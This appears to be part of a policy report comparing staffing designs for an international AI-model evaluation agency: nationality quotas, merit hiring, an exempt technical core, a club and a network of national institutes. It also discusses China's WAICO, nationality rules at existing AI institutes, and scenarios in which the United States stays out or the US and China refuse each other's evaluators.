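Before hiring anyone, the agency's founders could test whether officials give more weight to an evaluation team's nationality or to its experience. They could show officials in several dozen countries the same fictional evaluation of a dangerous model, varying only the team's nationality (all American, American and Chinese, or drawn from ten countries) and whether it had worked at a frontier laboratory. Officials may answer differently when a real model from their own country is at stake.

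## Comparing complete staffing designs

Such a survey would tell the founders what kind of team officials trust, but they would still have to combine a formula, a list of exempt posts and a way of choosing people. These choices affect one another, so it makes more sense to compare complete designs than to pick the best option for each. Five seem realistic:

- UN-style ranges. The model agency counts all 300 posts and gives each member state a desirable range, with 0–2 for the smallest states.
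- Merit with publication. The agency hires the best candidates from anywhere, has no quota, and publishes its staff's nationalities by grade and department.
- An exempt core. The agency hires specialists by anonymous practical test and applies the ranges only to everyone else. An expert panel with a cap of two members per nationality reviews its methods and findings.
- A club. One AI power and its allies run the agency, and only their citizens can work there.
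- A network. National AI institutes do the testing, and a secretariat of about 30 people coordinates them and compares their results.

### Who would work there

Suppose the agency needs 100 specialists (60 evaluators and 40 people in chip design and model security) and 200 other professionals. As before, 70 per cent of qualified specialists are American or Chinese, split equally between the two countries. The club in the table is led by the United States and does not include China.

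| Design | American and Chinese staff | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|
| UN-style ranges | 74 of 300 (25%) | Agency staff |
| Merit with publication | 90 of 300 (30%) | Agency staff |
| Exempt core | 119 of 300 (40%) | Agency staff, with the panel reviewing it |
| Club | 104–114 of 300 (35–38%), all American | Agency staff and people on loan from members |
| Network | 7 of 30 (23%) | Employees of national institutes |

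The first three designs would have the same technical team of 100 specialists, 70 of them American or Chinese. UN-style ranges allow this because 100 is just below the break-even point of 105 calculated earlier. At this size, the ranges would not reduce the agency's technical ability.

The difference is in the other 200 jobs. Under UN-style ranges, Americans and Chinese could hold only four of these jobs at the midpoint of their ranges, or 15 at the upper limits. Neither government is likely to accept so few, because these jobs include most of the managers. If the two countries held 20 of them, the agency would have room for only about 77 specialists at the midpoint and 93 at the upper limits.

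The merit figure assumes that Americans and Chinese win 10 per cent of the other jobs. If they won 25 per cent, their total would be 120. The exempt core produces almost the same number, even though it has a quota. The 70 American and Chinese specialists would not count towards the ranges, so the two countries would look underrepresented until they had another 49 staff, and recruiters would have a reason to favour their nationals.

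The agency could correct this by counting exempt staff when it decides which countries are underrepresented, but never using that count to reject a specialist. With 70 people in the core, the United States and China would be close to their combined midpoint of 74 and would get little or no preference for other jobs. This version of the exempt core would closely resemble UN-style ranges, but it would keep technical posts exempt if the agency needed more of them.

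The club's figure depends on who joins. Americans would make up 54 of the 100 if every other country with specialists became a member, and 64 if the other members had only two-thirds of the remaining specialists. The table is also based on the assumption that Americans hold a quarter of the other jobs.

### How each design could fail

UN-style ranges would probably fail because managers would use consultants to get around them. A manager who could not hire another American evaluator would bring one in as a consultant, and the official figures would stay balanced while the technical work moved to people they don't count. The founders should track the share of evaluation work that non-staff do. If it rises while evaluation posts stay vacant, the ranges are already too tight.

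Under the merit design, the agency might drift towards hiring from a few countries, even for jobs that people from many countries could do. Early staff would recommend former colleagues, and applicants from elsewhere would conclude that they had little chance. The drift would be visible sooner in the share of Americans and Chinese among lawyers and managers than in their share of all staff, because many evaluators are expected to be American or Chinese from the start. Publishing these figures would not be enough to reverse the drift, since nobody would have to act on them.

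An exempt core could split the agency into a technical half that makes the important decisions and an international half that organises meetings. The panel is supposed to prevent this, but part-time members might be unable to check the work. If the panel approves every method on first submission, it is probably not checking them closely. Another warning sign would be a growing number of policy jobs with "technical" in the title.

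A club might do excellent work that nobody outside it accepts. Countries that could not join would set up their own body, and the two might publish incompatible findings about the same model. Governments would then cite whichever finding suited them. Early warning signs would be non-members no longer sending observers or refusing to let the club's staff see their models.

In a network, the danger is that each institute is lenient with domestic companies. The secretariat could not easily tell, because it would see reports rather than the tests. It should worry if an institute sends summaries instead of full records, or if none of the institute's adverse findings concerns a domestic company.

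The ratings below are matters of judgement.

| Design | Competence | Legitimacy | Developing countries | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-style ranges | Good for up to about 100 specialists | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Merit with publication | Very good | Fair at best | Weak | Fair |
| Exempt core | Very good | Fair to good | Fair | Fair |
| Club | Good | Good inside, poor outside | Very weak | Good |
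| Network | Good in a few countries | Fair | Weak, unless the savings pay for training | Good |

None of the designs represents developing countries well. UN-style ranges would give Africa about 38 posts, but the agency would still have to find the candidates, and few of them would be evaluators at first. The network would offer the fewest posts, though it would also save about 270 salaries. A tenth of those savings could pay for about 27 trainees from countries with few specialists, at full professional cost.

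The security ratings differ less than they may seem to, because any design could use the access rules described earlier. The network rates well mainly because companies could keep their model weights in their own countries.

### What proposals say about staff

People who have proposed AI institutions have paid far more attention to functions than to staffing. In its final report of September 2024, the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity, recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat rather than an agency. The office would draw on existing UN bodies, and a stronger institution with powers to monitor and verify was left for later. This largely settles the staffing rule, because the office would come under the Charter and share the Secretariat's ranges. As calculated earlier, those ranges would do almost nothing to make a single office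 international.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four models: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance body for standards and compliance, a collaborative to develop AI and spread access to it, and a joint safety laboratory. It notes that institutions could divide these functions in several ways. Staffing rules could also differ between institutions, so a commission might have a nationality cap while the laboratory hired purely on merit.

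The joint laboratory would have the best case for hiring on merit alone, because other scientists could repeat its experiments and a government would not need to trust the people who ran them. It would lose much of this advantage if it went on to judge particular companies' models, because outsiders could not repeat tests on confidential weights. The laboratory would also need large amounts of computing power, and whichever government supplied it might expect jobs in return.

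*Foundations for the Future* (2021) addresses staffing most directly. It predicts that founding states will demand some representation among the staff, possibly for political reasons that have little to do with expertise, and suggests supplementing the staff with outside networks or expert groups. This is nearly the reverse of the exempt core, since governments would get their share of the staff and the agency would find its experts elsewhere. But the permanent staff might not know enough to tell good outside advice from bad.

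An earlier proposal, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), expects violations of AI rules to be hard to detect without technical skills that weaker countries probably lack, which would create severe imbalances of power. It concludes that a new organisation should start with informal cooperation and non-binding rules, though binding rules seem desirable later. A gradual start would also help with staffing, because the agency could train people from weaker countries before it needed them to judge a dispute.

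Draft treaties can protect governments in other ways, such as through the Council veto in the superintelligence treaty described earlier. But a veto can only block a decision, and a government that distrusts the staff will also want to know what the staff failed to look for.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is meant to build skills, match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, and coordinate standards. It is not the kind of agency this report considers, because its tasks do not include testing frontier models or inspecting data centres, but it could become a rival to such an agency or a foundation for it.

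Another eight countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan or any EU member state. China became the first country to ratify when its legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later there were 38 founding members and China was still working to get the organisation running, according to a foreign ministry statement.

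The international law professor Magliveras (2026) has analysed the agreement. WAICO has a Council of member states, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The one geographical rule he describes applies to the Council's chair, whom members elect "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". This rule takes the geographical half of the Charter's staffing rule and applies it to a political post, where competence matters less. The Secretariat's leadership was still unsettled when SESEC wrote.

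The first few members to ratify could strongly influence the staff rules. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras points out that two members would then be enough for a quorum. If the members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting would decide, so China and one other country could adopt rules that later members would have to accept or renegotiate.

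The International Mangrove Center, a much smaller organisation in China, is an example of how such rules can come about. Its draft staff rules, which its council considered in Shenzhen in July 2026, provide for 14 posts. The interim secretariat wrote them and asked governments for comments in January and again in the spring, but received no requests for changes either time. Only the third draft, which it sent out 18 days before the meeting, added a preference for applicants from member states over equally qualified outsiders and the option of borrowing staff from members.

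The founders of an AI agency should not assume that they can leave staffing until after the treaty and debate it thoroughly then, even though governments would probably read WAICO's staff rules more carefully because AI is more contentious than mangroves. Preferring members over outsiders also does nothing to balance staffing among the members.

WAICO would need such a balance more than the model agency would. In The Economist's ranking of countries by where authors work, China has 37 per cent of the authors, while Brazil, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa together have about 0.1 per cent. If WAICO ever hired evaluators from its own members on merit, nearly all of them would be Chinese, and limiting their number might leave it with hardly any evaluators.

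WAICO's budget rules could also affect its staffing. Members will pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), and the Council may also consider their level of development. The UPU's classes run from 50 units down to half a unit for the least developed countries, so the highest contribution is 100 times the lowest. At the UN, the highest rate is 22,000 times the lowest. A staff formula based on WAICO's contributions would therefore give small countries a much larger share of posts than the UN's formula does. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments if the Council agrees, and donors' money often pays for staff outside the quota.

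Training may matter more than the Secretariat's few jobs. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. That is 1,000 a year, far more than the model agency could train. Short courses will not produce frontier evaluators, but they could give many countries officials who know Chinese models and Chinese colleagues. An AI agency that later recruited from those countries would hire partly from this group.

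Opinions differ on how important WAICO will become. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that an institution can gradually shape international practice by training officials and building networks. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks that so far WAICO mostly looks like a container for projects China already runs with individual countries. The nationalities of its first senior staff, and how WAICO chooses them, should give some indication of who is right.

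### Nationality rules at existing institutes

The bodies that test frontier models for governments mostly hire citizens of the countries they serve. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can in principle hire citizens of any of the 27 member states, but normally no one else. National institutes usually recruit more narrowly. Britain's AI Security Institute follows civil service rules, which open most jobs to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other Europeans, provided they have the right to work in Britain. The equivalent American centre is part of the Commerce Department, and a 1976 order by President Ford limits most civil service jobs to Americans.

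The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a test of geographical balancing in technical AI work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites reporting that the office struggled to fill vacancies, including leadership posts, partly because of pressure to balance hiring among member states. Slow procedures and internal administrative requirements also contributed, so the effect of geography alone is unknown. If balancing did slow hiring there, it would probably slow it more at a universal agency, because the EU has many AI researchers and no rivalry among its members comparable to that between the United States and China.

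These rules limit what a network could achieve. A secretariat with staff from 20 countries would still receive its American results from a mostly American team and its British results from a mostly British one. It could compensate by asking two institutes to test the same model separately, but that would double the work, and only a few institutes could test a frontier model.

International standards bodies offer a partial model. The committee on AI standards described in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had 39 participating countries and 26 observers, and one organisation represents each country. Most of these organisations know less about AI than the safety institutes do, so the paper recommends that the institutes advise them or supply experts. A network could similarly give every country a voting representative and have the institutes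 provide the evidence.

The secretariat's location would also matter. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) finds that a permanent, independent secretariat gives the best continuity and can keep any one participant from taking control, but warns that the host may gain influence. In a secretariat of 30, ten local recruits would be a third of the staff. ICAO, based in Montreal, has 46 Canadians on its staff, which suggests that an agency could easily hire that many locally.

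### What governments would probably prefer

Governments' positions on related questions give some idea of which design each would favour, though positions on an actual agency could differ.

The United States would probably rather have no universal agency. It voted against the UN AI Panel and has warned against global governance of AI. A commentary published by Ludovika, a university in Budapest, attributes the country's absence from WAICO to opposition to regulating AI. Among the five designs, the network would leave the United States with the most control, because American officials would test American models. An American-led club might also appeal to it if the purpose were security. If it had to accept a universal agency, its past defence of the desirable ranges suggests that it would want the UN formula, which would entitle it to about 37 posts at the midpoint.

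China presents itself as the defender of universal membership. Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, speaking at the same event, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". UN-style ranges would fit this position and also suit China's interests, because it pays a fifth of the UN's budget but has far fewer UN staff than its range provides for. China would have little reason to like an exempt core if most of the evaluators came from American companies.

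The Group of 77 would probably want ranges that give more weight to membership and count every professional, regardless of contract. Its members may also care more about access to technology than about jobs. Blablová argues that erratic American rules, such as short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more predictable partner. If the agency offered African countries 38 posts but no training or computing power, they might turn to an organisation that offered training and computing power but no posts.

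The EU's preference is harder to infer. At the UN it has asked for proper use of the existing ranges, and for its own institutions it has preferred outreach to reserved jobs. It also has binding AI rules to enforce, so it needs reliable evaluators and would not want to wait for a universal agency. This suggests it would favour a network with the AI Office as one of the main institutes, perhaps alongside a UN body where all countries have a say. Ludovika's commentary suggests that the EU stayed out of WAICO because its approach to regulation is too different, which would also make it wary of any agency that set weaker rules than its own.

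### If the United States stays out

The agency's greatest loss would be the right to examine American companies' models, which made up more than half of the notable models in 2025. It would also lose 22 per cent of its budget, equal to the average cost of 66 posts, unless other members paid more.

The effect on staffing depends on whether non-members' citizens may apply. If they may, the merit design and the exempt core could still have about 35 American specialists. The US government could discourage them, and export rules might stop them from using some of what they know, but many might come anyway. UN-style ranges would need a special rule, because non-members have no range.

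If only citizens of member countries may apply, a merit-based team of 100 would include about 54 Chinese specialists, and few Western governments would accept its findings about Chinese models. Under UN-style ranges with the ceiling on contributions, China's midpoint would be about 40, so at least 14 of those 54 posts would have to go to people from other countries. The agency would lose some strong candidates to the quota when it most needed a staff that was not seen as Chinese.

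The exempt core has an advantage here because its panel members serve in a personal capacity, so their governments need not take part. Two Americans sit on the UN AI Panel even though the United States voted against it. Two panel members cannot replace 35 specialists, but they could tell American readers whether the agency's methods were sound.

An American-led club could not survive without the United States. Its remaining members would have at most 30 per cent of the world's specialists, although they could still form a useful agency if enough people were qualified. The network would continue with one fewer institute. In 2024, Britain's institute tested some American models before their release by arrangement with the companies, so the remaining institutes might keep some access without US participation, although the companies could end it at any time.

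### If each power refuses the other's nationals

If the United States and China refused each other's evaluators, the refusals would affect the first three designs equally, because all three would have the same 60 evaluators: 21 Americans, 21 Chinese and 18 from other countries. Only those 18 could work in both countries.

Suppose every important test requires two evaluators of different nationalities. Before the refusals, an American could work with a Chinese colleague, and the agency could run 30 tests at once. Afterwards, every pair would need at least one person from a third country, so the agency could run only 18 tests, 40 per cent fewer. Another 24 Americans and Chinese would have no partner. With 30 evaluators from third countries instead of 18, the agency could still run all 30 tests.

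The number of third-country evaluators therefore matters more in this situation than the balance between Americans and Chinese, and none of the three designs does much to raise it. UN-style ranges limit each country's total but do not control which jobs its nationals do. The merit design has no target for third-country evaluators, and an exempt core frees these posts from geographical rules. Any of the three could add a target that half of the evaluators come from neither power. Meeting it would mean passing over some stronger American and Chinese candidates, though everyone appointed would still have to pass the same test. The agency could also keep a list of trained specialists from other countries, as the weapons inspectors for Iraq did, and call on them when a refusal left a team short.

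China might not treat American allies as neutral for long. If it refused their evaluators too, only the eight from elsewhere could work in both countries. The target should therefore include people from countries that neither power sees as the other's ally, although these people are the hardest to find. India, Brazil and Singapore are possible sources, but only Singapore already has many researchers at this level for its size, with about 3 per cent of the conference authors.

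A club would have no Chinese staff, so its work at home would change little, but it would also have no access to Chinese companies. The network would be the easiest to keep running, because American and Chinese evaluators would each stay in their own country, but neither government would have much reason to believe the other's results. The secretariat could ask a third institute, perhaps Singapore's, to design a sealed set of tests that each company runs on its own computers while third-country staff watch. The two governments could then compare scores on the same tests.
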